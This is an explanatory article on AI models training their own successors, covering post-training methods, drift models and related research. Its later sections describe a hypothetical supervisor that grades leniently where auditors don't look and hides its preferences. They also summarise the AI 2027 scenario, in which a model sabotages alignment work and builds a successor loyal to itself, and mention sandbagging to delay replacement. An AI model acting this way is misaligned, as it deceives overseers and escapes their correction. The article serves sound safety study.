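# When AI Models Train Their Own Copies: How Character Could Hold, Drift or Compound Across Generations

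## What it means for a model to train its own copy

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. For early chat assistants, people decided which behaviour to reward by writing sample answers and ranking the model's attempts. Developers now give much of this work to language models, and in some experiments the supervising model and the model in training start out identical. The supervisor writes practice tasks and grades its copy's answers, and the trained copy may then supervise the next round. Any quirk in the supervisor's values or manner can therefore pass to the next generation, and whether it fades or grows depends on the details of the training.

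### From predicting text to answering questions

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training then gives the model its usual behaviour as an assistant, and developers do most of their deliberate work on character in this phase. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), illustrates the difference. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

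Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first of three methods that recur in this training. It works the same way as pretraining, but on a small, selective set of prompts paired with chosen answers. The model learns to make those answers more probable, token by token. Nothing in the data marks an answer as bad, so the model imitates incidental habits in the chosen answers along with the intended ones.

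Preference optimisation works on pairs, a preferred answer and a rejected one to the same prompt. Its most common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a prompt $q$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the learner minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|q)}\right)$$

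Here $\pi$ is the probability that the learner gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model (usually the learner as it was before this stage), and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the learner's probability of giving the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, rises above what it was under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the learner close to the reference model.

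In reinforcement learning, the learner writes new answers during training, a judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the judge can be a program that checks the result. Character has no correct answer to check against, so the score has to come from a person, a reward model (a separate network that learns to predict people's rankings), or a language model with written criteria.

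Developers usually combine these methods. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, post-trained its open model *Olmo 3* (2025) with SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

### Who does what

Post-training involves several jobs. Somebody writes the standard, which may be a model spec (a document stating how the model should behave and why) or just instructions to raters. Somebody writes the tasks. A judge decides which answers to reward or keep. The learner is the model whose weights change, and an auditor decides whether the trained model is fit for use.

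Models already do much of this. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning from two other developers' models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the preference pairs needed no judge, because a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. A model can also take over the judging, either by labeling preferences that are then used to train a reward model or by assigning the scores itself during reinforcement learning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes both methods. Some reward models even supply part of the standard by generating their own principles for each task before judging it.

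In these cases the supervisor is mostly a different model from the learner. *AudioRSI* (2026), on models that reason about sound, instead uses a copy of the learner's weights as the judge, prompted to compare lines of reasoning rather than produce them. *DRACO* (2026) partly measures how good such a judge is. It took the questions that GPT-5.4 had answered as judge during a training run and put them to the learner from one training step earlier. The learner applied a ready-made rubric nearly as well as GPT-5.4 but was not good at the judge's other two jobs. It had only a single call with no extended reasoning, so the result probably understates how well a model can judge itself.

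### One prompt, supervised by people

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which remains the clearest case of human supervision. Suppose a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. One of 40 contractors, all hired after a screening test, writes a good answer. About 13,000 prompts with such answers go into supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3. The fine-tuned model then produces several answers to each of a set of similar prompts, and a contractor ranks them. Rankings on 33,000 prompts train a reward model, which then scores new answers to another 31,000 prompts that no person has labelled.

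So here too, a model directly judges the answers in the last step. The supervision counts as human because the reward model's scores are based on people's rankings, and because the developer can collect new rankings of the newest model's answers and fit a new reward model to them. People also did the audit, in which contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced it.

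Ouyang and colleagues note that this standard captures the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A fixed human standard does not change when the model changes, but it can still be narrow or mistaken.

### One prompt, supervised by the model

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave nearly all of these jobs to a single model, Qwen 3.6-27B. People supplied an eight-section model spec, a list of 12 subject domains and descriptions of three sources of trouble, such as a malicious user, and the model did the rest of the construction.

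The model first invents a situation in which an AI research assistant runs an ecology project's knowledge base and retrieves information faster when it keeps data from abandoned phases of the project. The model then writes two nearly identical tasks. In both, a scientist requests an analysis that combines old and current data, and the project lead approves. In one, the lead also lets the assistant keep the old data for future queries. In the other, the approval covers only that one analysis, not keeping the data.

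For each version, the model writes six pass-or-fail criteria, one answer that should pass, and two that should fail. For example, one failing answer to the permissive version clears the old data anyway, to be safe, and one failing answer to the restrictive version keeps it because retrieval will be quicker. In further calls, the same model checks that the sample answers pass and fail as intended and that the criteria agree with the spec. To test difficulty, the model then attempts the tasks without seeing the spec, and the pair is kept only if at least one attempt fails a criterion. The training set therefore consists of cases where the model's ordinary behaviour departs from its own reading of the spec, which is some reason to expect such a loop to correct errors as well as introduce them.

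Training comes next. For supervised fine-tuning, the model answers each prompt 16 times with the spec in view, grades all 16, and keeps the answer that meets the most criteria among those that comply with the whole spec. For reinforcement learning, the score is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} \times R_{\text{spec}}$$

The two terms are the share of criteria met and the share of spec sections satisfied. An answer that meets five of six criteria and satisfies seven of eight sections scores about 0.73.

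Zhang and colleagues ran this process for one round and tested the result on outside benchmarks, so the starting model did not do the final audit. If it also decided whether its copy was good enough to release, people would control only the spec and the short list of topics.

Even if the text of a spec stays the same, its application can change with the model. One criterion in the permissive version requires that the answer impose no unnecessary restrictions. The spec does not cover old ecology data. When the model wrote the criterion, it decided that clearing the data was an unnecessary restriction, and it relied on the same reading when it checked the task and graded the answers. Some people would call clearing the data a harmless precaution. If the model's reading is wrong, every later check shares the error. *CARE* (2026), on customer-service agents, describes this problem in general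 terms as shared bias between generator and evaluator. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies the model's own interpretation of its spec.

### The choices that later results turn on

With more than one generation, the starting point of each new learner matters a great deal. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes two options for this starting point. In both, $M_0$ is the original model, $M_j$ is the model after generation $j$, and $D_j$ is the data that trains it. $M_j$ then generates the next dataset, $D_{j+1}$.

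$$\text{Reset: } M_j = \text{train}(M_0, D_j) \qquad \text{Continued: } M_j = \text{train}(M_{j-1}, D_j)$$

Under reset, a trait reaches the next generation only if it appears in the data and the original model learns it again. Under continued training, the trait is already in the weights, and each round adds to whatever is there. Roe and colleagues also used each round's starting checkpoint as the DPO reference model, so the reference changed every generation under continued training but stayed the same under reset.

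A developer can freeze the judge for the whole experiment, replace it with the newest model once per generation, or let it change with the learner during training. SIGMA uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge. A frozen self-judge does not drift, but it is no substitute for a human standard because it grades every later generation by the starting model's quirks.

Methods also differ in how much outside information they use. AudioRSI adds its self-critique score, weighted by $\alpha$, to a score for getting the right answer, so every update depends partly on an external fact. Other methods mix in human demonstrations. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks such signals from formal proof checkers at the strong end to a model's unaided self-assessment at the weak end, and reports that demonstrated self-improvement follows the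 same order. A model that grades its copy's honesty or tact without outside evidence is close to the weak end.

### What character is and how to measure it

Character here means a model's stable tendencies in values, manner and judgement, shown in its behaviour across many situations. A trait is one measurable part of character, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user regardless of merit). Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) stress manner in *Open Character Training*. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have different personas and asked each one where to buy steroids. The caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined to help with the purchase, each in a recognisably different way. The definition also includes values because some personas in the same study differed in whether they served or sabotaged the user.

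Asking a model to describe itself is an easy but poor way to measure this. Maiya and colleagues cite studies in which self-reports correlated only weakly with people's perceptions of a model's persona. They instead instruct a model to choose one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, and adopt it without revealing which it chose. The model then answers an ordinary user's prompt, and a judge model infers the trait from the answer. From 25,000 such judgements, they compute Elo scores, as used in chess, for how readily the model adopts each trait. This method can detect unintended changes in traits.

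Roe and colleagues track one trait at a time. GPT-4o-mini scores each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, because a model can earn a high trait score by repeating itself. They count a run as amplification if, from the fourth cycle onward, the trait score rises at least 15 points above that of the model first given the trait. The threshold is meant to exceed the noise in the scoring. A third approach puts the model in a staged situation. One benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used casts the model as an email agent facing replacement and counts how often it attempts blackmail or leaks documents.

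All of these need someone or something to interpret the answers, and the first two use another language model. In a study of drift, this scorer should stay the same across generations, because a newest-generation model grading its own generation's character could shift along with that character and report no change.

### Recursive self-improvement, and whether the copy is the same model

The loop overlaps with an older and broader idea, now called recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine surpassing every human intellect could design still better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yampolskiy's classification, which separates weak forms, in which a system gets better within a fixed framework, from a strong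 form, in which its ability to improve itself improves. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which can rewrite the evaluation criteria too. SIGMA doesn't fit neatly into either of their categories, because its judge is fixed for the round but is hardly external.

Developers also define self-improvement inconsistently. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some companies count any AI feedback on model improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. Under the broad definition, self-improvement has been under way for years, since engineers already use one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

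Most of this debate concerns capability, which can change independently of character. A model could write all the code for its successor while people kept control of the standard for the successor's values. A model could also retrain copies of itself for ten generations and make them more flattering but no more capable. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a change is an improvement only relative to some criterion, and that the criterion has to stay meaningful as the system changes. The word "improvement" therefore assumes that such a criterion exists, which is in question here.

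Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Supervisor and learner can have identical weights when training begins, so a retrained copy can literally be the same model, but only until the first update. After that, they still have a common origin. Under reset, the first and fifth generations are more like siblings, since each is one round of training away from the same original. Under continued training, the fifth descends from the first, and its weights reflect every round of training in between.

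Models that start from the same weights can end up with very different characters. Maiya and colleagues produced 11 different personas from each of three starting models. They also found that the three models became more similar in character after character training, even though they came from different developers and had different weights. The average correlation between the models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before the training to 0.87 after it.

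## Mathematical models: a moving judge compared with a fixed human standard

The simplest difference between supervision by a copy and supervision by people is that the copy's standard shifts when the learner does, while the human standard stays fixed. The one-line formula below works out what follows from that difference. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted them to a training run. Published theory on chains of learners, on retraining with selected data and on evolution among AI systems covers some of what the formula leaves out, but conflicts with it on how much change a fixed judge can cause.

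### One trait and one judge

Take a single trait, such as how often a model flatters a user when it shouldn't. Let $d$ be the learner's deviation from the human standard as its authors intended it. At $d = 0$ the learner does what they wanted, and at $d = 0.02$ it flatters on two more prompts in every hundred than they wanted. The judge has its own target, at a deviation of $gd + b$. The number $g$ describes how closely the target follows the learner, and $b$ is a small bias that is present even when the learner has no deviation. Each generation of training moves the learner a fraction $k$ of the way from its current position to the judge's target:

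$$d_{\text{next}} = d + k(gd + b - d) + \text{noise}$$

Collecting the terms in $d$ gives

$$d_{\text{next}} = [1 - k(1-g)]\,d + kb + \text{noise}$$

The bracket is the carry-over factor, the share of a deviation that remains after one generation. (It plays a role somewhat like heritability in the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict the response to selection.)

A fixed human standard gives $g = 0$, because the target stays at $b$ however the learner changes. A frozen copy of the starting model also gives $g = 0$, though $b$ is then the model's quirk rather than the raters'. When the newest model judges its own copy and its taste matches its behaviour exactly, $g = 1$. Having the judge consult a written spec might keep $g$ somewhat below 1. It is also possible for $g$ to exceed 1. For example, a mildly flattering model that always ranked the most flattering of several answers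 first would push its copy to be more flattering than itself.

With $k = 0.5$, $b = 0.02$, no noise and a learner that starts at $d = 0$, the deviation develops as follows.

| $g$ | Carry-over factor | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed standard) | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.020 | settles at 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.128 | settles at 0.20 |
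| 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.200 | rises 0.01 per generation |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.573 | rises faster and faster |

When $0 \le g < 1$, the deviation settles at $b/(1-g)$. At $g = 0.9$, that is ten times the judge's bias. The formula doesn't include the training strength $k$, so gentler training slows the drift but doesn't reduce its final size.

All four cases are identical after one generation because the learner starts with no deviation for the judge to follow. The results under the three moving judges are still close after five generations. A one-round experiment that starts from a well-behaved model therefore can't show whether its loop would settle or run away. Planting a deviation first is more informative. If $d$ starts at 0.5, after one generation it is 0.26 under the fixed standard and 0.485, 0.51 and 0.56 under the three moving judges, although a noisy scorer could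 still miss the differences among the last three.

The formula assumes continued training. Under reset, if the original weights have no deviation, the rule becomes $d_{\text{next}} = k(gd + b)$. The carry-over factor is then $kg$, so with $g = 1.2$ it falls from 1.1 to 0.6, and the deviation settles at 0.025. Runaway growth would need $g$ above 2. Reset protects against this only when training is short or weak. As $k$ approaches 1, the learner ends up at the judge's target wherever it began, and continued training and reset both have a carry-over factor close to $g$.

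### What noise adds

Repeated training runs with the same judge never give exactly the same result. Suppose each generation adds a random deviation with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 20 generations, the spread between runs is about 0.012 under the fixed standard, because each deviation halves in every later generation. The spread is 0.030 at $g = 0.9$. At $g = 1$ nothing removes the deviations, so the total deviation follows a random walk and the spread reaches 0.045.

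At $g = 1.2$ the spread is 0.145. Most of it comes from the early rounds, because the first generation's random deviation grows about sixfold by the end. If the judge had no bias, chance in the early rounds would determine whether a line of copies became more flattering or more curt.

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) exactly solves a case with a carry-over factor of 1. Riis fits a simple word-frequency model to a body of text, replaces some of the text with the model's output, refits and repeats. The expected share of any rare word stays the same from one generation to the next, while random variation around it accumulates. Population geneticists call this process Wright-Fisher drift.

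Unlike the one-number formula, this model can lose a word permanently. If generated text replaces the whole corpus and a word happens not to appear in it, the word's frequency stays at zero. A word with frequency $p$ has a probability of $(1-p)^M$ of not appearing in a batch of $M$ words. In a batch of 120,000 words, the size Riis used in an experiment on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a word with a frequency of one in 100,000 has about a 30% chance of not appearing. Behaviour that only shows up on unusual prompts might be fragile in the same way if the training data contain few such prompts. Researchers call a related loss model collapse. Larger batches shrink the effect, and Riis does not claim that large language models follow these equations.

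### Shared blind spots

A judge can only register the distance between an answer and its own target. In the one-number model that distance is

$$d - (gd + b) = (1-g)\,d - b$$

A fixed standard measures the whole deviation, apart from a small offset. At $g = 0.9$, the moving judge measures only a tenth of it. At $g = 1$, the deviation cancels out, so the judge gives the same score whether the learner flatters too often on 2% of prompts or on 40%. At $g = 1.2$, the measured distance is negative and growing in size, so the judge's scores imply that the learner hasn't gone far enough. Drift continues without limit in the last two cases, and a developer who monitored it with the newest judge would get no warning in either.

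Asking the judge more often doesn't help much. If $n$ gradings each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Averaging the scores of ten judges cuts the variance to a tenth of a single judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 82% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging repeated gradings by one model removes slips, but not a misreading it repeats every time, such as the arguable misreading in SIGMA's ecology task.

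A judge that starts out separate from the learner can also come to share its errors. To keep the human standard current in iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers refit the reward model on answers from the newest learner. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the learner therefore influences its future judge through the answers it supplies as training data.

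They split the true effect of a training update into two parts, the usual push toward higher reward and a term for how the update will steer the reward model. Standard training omits the second term. The learner then exploits the reward model's errors by giving poor answers that score well, and the feedback on those answers reinforces the errors. They restore the missing term by penalising that steering, and they report that this prevented the collapse in controlled environments and in a pipeline using Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. So $g$ can rise above zero in a pipeline where nobody has decided to let the model supervise itself. How far it rises in practice depends on how strongly the judge's errors correlate with the learner's, which can't be derived from the theory.

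### Chains of learners without a judge

Some of what passes between generations involves no grading, because the learner imitates examples that the supervisor writes. The closest established theory comes from research on how human languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a chain in which each learner hears utterances from the previous learner, infers a language, and produces utterances for the next.

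Each learner begins with a prior, $P(h)$, the probability it assigns to each possible language $h$ before hearing anything. It combines the prior with the data $x$ by Bayes' rule, and picks a language at random in proportion to the resulting probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding any given language in the chain converges to its prior probability. The key step is an identity:

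$$\sum_x P(h|x)\,P(x) = P(h), \qquad P(x) = \sum_{h'} P(x|h')\,P(h')$$

If one generation's languages follow the prior, their utterances follow the distribution $P(x)$ that the next generation expects. Averaging the next generation's conclusions over those utterances gives back the prior. A standard theorem on random processes then guarantees that the chain converges to the prior from any starting point, provided it can get from every language to every other and doesn't cycle. Intuitively, the first speaker's influence fades because their language enters the chain only once, while the prior acts in every generation.

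With two languages, the calculation is much like the one-number model. The languages can stand for two dispositions, candid and flattering. If a learner trained by a candid supervisor turns out flattering 5% of the time, and one trained by a flattering supervisor turns out candid 15% of the time, then in the long run 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, of generations are candid. The gap between the probability of a candid model and that 75% is multiplied by 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8 each generation, so 0.8 plays the same role as the carry-over factor. A chain that begins with a flattering model has a 67% chance of being candid ten generations later. More data per generation makes transmission more faithful and convergence slower, but the chain still converges to the prior.

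The proof requires that every learner has the same prior and that nothing enters the chain from outside. The first requirement fits reset much better than continued training, where each generation's starting weights differ. Under those conditions, what the original weights make easy to learn eventually matters more than the first supervisor's character. The chain should tend back toward a finished assistant if the original weights belong to one, but if they belong to a base model, the effects of careful character training in the first supervisor could be lost.

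The result also assumes that learners pick a language at random from their posterior. If they always choose the most probable language instead, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between generations. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning a language model closely resembles either procedure, so the result is better evidence of a tendency than of a particular endpoint.

### Retraining on selected answers

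Adding a judge to the chain changes the outcome considerably, even if the judge never moves. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, had image generators in mind, where a user sees four versions of a picture, keeps one, and the kept pictures end up in later training data. In their model, the generator produces $K$ candidates, and the judge picks candidate $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is a fixed reward. The next generator trains only on the picks. With many candidates per choice, the probability of an output after one round is

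$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

so after $t$ rounds the original probability has been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to a constant. Small preferences add up. If two answers start out equally likely and the judge's reward for the flattering one is higher by 0.1, its odds grow by about 10.5% a round, and after 20 rounds it makes up 88% of the two.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises until it reaches the highest level the original generator could produce, and that the variation in reward vanishes. They also show that $t$ rounds of this process are equivalent to a single run of RLHF in which the penalty for moving away from the starting model is proportional to $1/t$, so the penalty weakens with each round.

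The one-number model understates how far a learner can drift under a fixed standard. It assumes that the judge has a target close to what people intended and that the learner stops on reaching it. But when a judge only picks the better of several answers, the learner keeps moving in the direction the judge prefers until there is nothing better left to pick. A slight preference for flattery can therefore lead to answers that always flatter, even if the judge never changes. The carry-over factor describes how a deviation feeds back through the judge, but it is of little use for predicting how far a fixed judge will move the learner.

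Selection can change a trait even when the judge does not score that trait directly. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 small images a round and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier could label with confidence. The reward did not specify any category, but over ten rounds the mix of categories became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of image than others.

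Adding outside data counteracts this. When the training set also included real images, the categories stayed roughly balanced while the reward still rose and then levelled off. The corresponding theorem shows that the model stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution as long as selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, or under a quarter when choosing among four pictures. The proofs for selected data also assume that the generator fits its training data perfectly, which no real generator does.

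In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model judges who also change. These judges are human users whose tastes shift a little after each round toward the average of what the generator now produces. Without outside data, the system can settle on any single output, so that the generator makes only that output and users want only that output. An output wins if it starts with a large enough lead in both the generator's output and the users' tastes. Either kind of judge can therefore drive a model to an extreme when it trains only on its own selected output. That extreme is whatever a fixed judge likes best, but with a moving judge it depends on what was ahead early on and may be something nobody would have chosen.

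Enough outside data leave one stable outcome, which the system reaches from any start. Let $\eta$ be the share of selected outputs in the training data. The proof needs

$$\eta\,L_p < 1 \ \text{ (fixed tastes)}, \qquad \eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1 \ \text{ (moving tastes)}$$

where $L_p$ and $L_w$ bound how sharply the selected data respond to changes in the generator and in users' tastes. The extra term is the price of a moving judge, since more of the training data have to come from outside to guarantee stability.

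Both conditions seem far stricter than necessary in practice. Users chose sharply in the main experiments, and at that setting the condition for moving tastes would limit selected outputs to roughly one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues used 10%, and the mix of images still stayed close to even over 20 rounds. With no outside data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of images to over 95% when users initially preferred them, and cats took over when users initially preferred cats.

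Those runs give limited evidence about moving tastes. Users' tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the generator's output per round, or at most 18% in 20 rounds, so the results came mostly from a nearly fixed preference. Wei and colleagues also tried other speeds and found the same lock-in.

The most practical result is that outside data works better when it is chosen to protect particular categories. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten image categories to keep at least 8% of the output each. When an even mix of real images made up half the training data, all four fell short. A mix chosen to protect those four met the target with only a third of the data coming from outside, at about two thirds of the cost of an even mix that also met it. If character behaves at all similarly, human-written examples would help most with the traits that a model's own judging tends to erode.

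### Evolution among self-designing systems

A single line of copies has no competitors, but if a developer trains several candidate successors and gives the most computing power to the one that performs best, those successors compete. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the extreme case, in which AI programs design their own successors and people control only how much computing power goes to each program's descendants. Harris calls that allocation the program's fitness. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, whereas a designed successor may have little in common with its designer, so Harris represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree.

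Fitness does not have to rise in this model, and it can fall to zero, for example if every program designs a slightly worse one. To guarantee improvement, Harris adds two assumptions: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which can only copy itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness already achieved, and over time nearly all the computing power goes to programs close to the highest fitness any lineage can reach.

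Harris then divides fitness into a part that a program earns by being useful and a part that it earns by deceiving its evaluators:

$$f = f_{\text{useful}} + f_{\text{deceptive}}$$

If some lineage can approach the maximum of both parts at once, evolution drives both to their maximum, because the total can reach its maximum only if each part does. In this theorem, stored copies make selection more reliable for everything that fitness rewards, including deception, though a developer might think of them as a safeguard.

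The argument depends heavily on the condition that one program can reach both maxima. Suppose that usefulness can earn up to 10 points and deception up to 3, but that pursuing one interferes with the other. If the best deceptive program earns 8 for usefulness and 3 for deception, its total of 11 beats an honest program's 10. If deceiving people well instead reduces usefulness by 6 points, the deceptive program totals only 7 and the honest program wins. Harris's result still implies that the population ends up at the highest total, but which program has that total depends on how well the evaluators catch deception.

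Harris's remedy is to replace human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Programs then gain nothing by fooling people, although they can still exploit flaws in the score itself (reward hacking). This remedy is hard to apply to character, because no computing task measures tact or honesty about uncertain matters. A developer who followed it literally would select only for capability and get whatever character came with it. Harris also leaves out communication between programs and any adaptation to how people behave.

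### How fixed a human standard is

The evaluators in Harris's deception argument are people, and their standard never changes. A pipeline can have a carry-over factor well below 1 and still reward the wrong thing in every generation. The raters may also be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues note that, according to its documentation, one widely used set of image ratings relied on raters mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Attackers can also exploit the process. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports image experiments in which attackers supplied some of the selections, and adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against them.

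The one-number model can express this as a larger $b$. If the human raters have a bias of 0.15 and a self-judging model has a bias of 0.02 with $g = 0.9$, the human-supervised learner gets close to 0.15 within a few generations and stays there. The self-supervised learner has reached only 0.13 after 20 generations and doesn't pass the human-supervised one until the 28th. Over a short enough series of generations, a careful model could be a better judge than careless people.

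Human standards also move. Developers revise their specs, and raters read model output all day. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. In the one-number model, some movement does little harm. At $g = 0.1$ the long-run deviation is 0.022 instead of 0.020, and even at $g = 0.5$ it is only 0.04. The deviation becomes serious when $g$ is close to 1, where the judge gets its opinions almost entirely from the learner. People whose views come mostly from elsewhere can be influenced a fair amount and still work as an anchor.

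Riis's analysis of selection points the same way. When publication merely reflects what is already common, the text loses any structure that a short-context model couldn't reproduce. Deeper structure persists, under certain technical conditions, when publication selects for quality, correctness or novelty by a standard independent of what is common. A human rater who approves whatever looks like normal assistant behaviour is closer to the first case.

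### What one number leaves out

A deviation in one character trait can increase deviations in others. Suppose that flattery and overconfidence each have a carry-over factor of 0.9, and that each also adds 0.2 of its own deviation to the other in every generation. A researcher who plants flattery alone sees it fall from 1 to 0.9 in the next generation and may conclude that it is dying out. But if both traits start at 1, both rise to 1.1 in the next generation and keep growing by 10% per generation. With several traits, the relevant number is the largest growth rate of any combination of them (the largest eigenvalue, in matrix terms), and tests of one trait at a time can miss it.

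The straight-line relationship also cannot hold indefinitely. At $g = 1.2$ the formula gives a deviation of 4.4 after 40 generations, but a share of prompts cannot exceed 1. Real growth would level off, perhaps before that limit, since a judge that overlooks slight flattery may object to grovelling. A judge could also do the opposite, correcting small lapses at first but losing the ability to recognise them once the learner, and so the judge, has moved far enough.

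An average can stay the same while the variation around it disappears, as the vanishing variance in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem illustrates. In all of these models the supervisor follows a fixed rule, so none of them covers a supervisor that anticipates what its successor will learn and chooses the training data accordingly.

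## Arguments about whether a model would pass on its values unchanged

A supervisor that can anticipate what its copy will learn can also choose what to pass on. The result depends on the supervisor's goals and how well it understands its own behaviour. Most of the arguments come from essays on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), and few are based on experiments.

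### Three supervisors, several generations each

The cases below use invented numbers and a hypothetical spec under which an assistant should be frank about problems in people's work and respect their decisions.

Suppose the supervising model has the aims its developers intended, but when a user's business plan has a serious flaw, it buries the criticism under praise in 20% of its answers. It detects this habit while grading old answers against the spec, so it writes practice tasks about badly flawed plans and rejects answers that hide the flaw. Its copy has the same aims but buries the criticism only 8% of the time, and the next generation does so 3% of the time. This process only corrects faults that some generation detects. If the model also gives slightly worse advice to people who write in broken English, and never compares that advice with what it gives other users, nothing in the process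 corrects the difference.

Suppose a well-meaning model takes "respect their decisions" too literally. The developers meant that the assistant shouldn't override people. The model thinks it shouldn't argue once someone has decided, and trains its copy accordingly. This shifts the copy's idea of a normal answer, so when it writes the next round of tasks, it treats even "are you sure?" as arguing. A generation later, mentioning a fact that might change the user's mind also counts as arguing. Each model would sincerely report that it follows the spec. The mistake doesn't have to grow, since every generation could misread the sentence in the same way. It grows here because each model learns what is normal from the model that trained it.

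A model could also understand the spec and disagree with it. For example, it might care more about finishing tasks than about being frank when frankness slows them down. It could then write frank examples for the situations auditors check, and grade leniently on long tasks that nobody reads. A copy that picked up this preference would also have a reason to hide it. Models have sometimes acted to preserve their existing values in training experiments, so this case has some basis. But instilling values in a successor is harder than preserving one's own, because the model has to know what its values are and which examples would teach them, and then the training has to work.

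After one generation, an auditor might find that the model that repairs its errors and the one that hides its preferences both score higher on frankness. The misreading might go undetected unless someone had written a test for it.

### A published scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) present a detailed scenario that ends with a disloyal model. They describe it as their best guess and one of many possible futures. They also say the literature has no consensus on what goals such models would develop, and they call their own account speculation.

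A fictional company called OpenBrain trains a line of models to follow its Spec. Agent-2 mostly follows it, apart from some sycophancy. It trains each day on data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-3 isn't plotting anything, but it is honest only where training can check it. Copies of Agent-3 try somewhat to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but they fail for much the same reasons as the human staff. They can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety.

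Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. Copies of both models grade Agent-4's work and conduct, and the grades feed into its training, so this stage closely resembles a model supervising its own copy. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. Agent-4 soon becomes too capable for Agent-3 to judge, and its oversight of itself fails unnoticed as its goals change. It ends up wanting to continue AI research and gain influence, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 while appearing to follow the Spec.

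In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 finds evidence that its successor, Agent-4, has been sabotaging alignment work: adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. So even in this pessimistic scenario, an older and weaker model is still useful as an auditor.

In the ending where the company continues anyway, Agent-4 faces an alignment problem of its own because it has many conflicting drives and can't settle which are its real goals. It therefore builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is loyal to Agent-4 but doesn't share its character. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* suggests that a model in this position might be reluctant to build a successor without robust guarantees, and might deliberately underperform to delay its replacement.

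The step from Agent-3 to Agent-4 is more relevant to present training methods than the later plotting. The standard gets lost because the supervisors mostly reward task performance, which is what they can check, and this can happen even if the supervisors are loyal.

### The case that errors shrink

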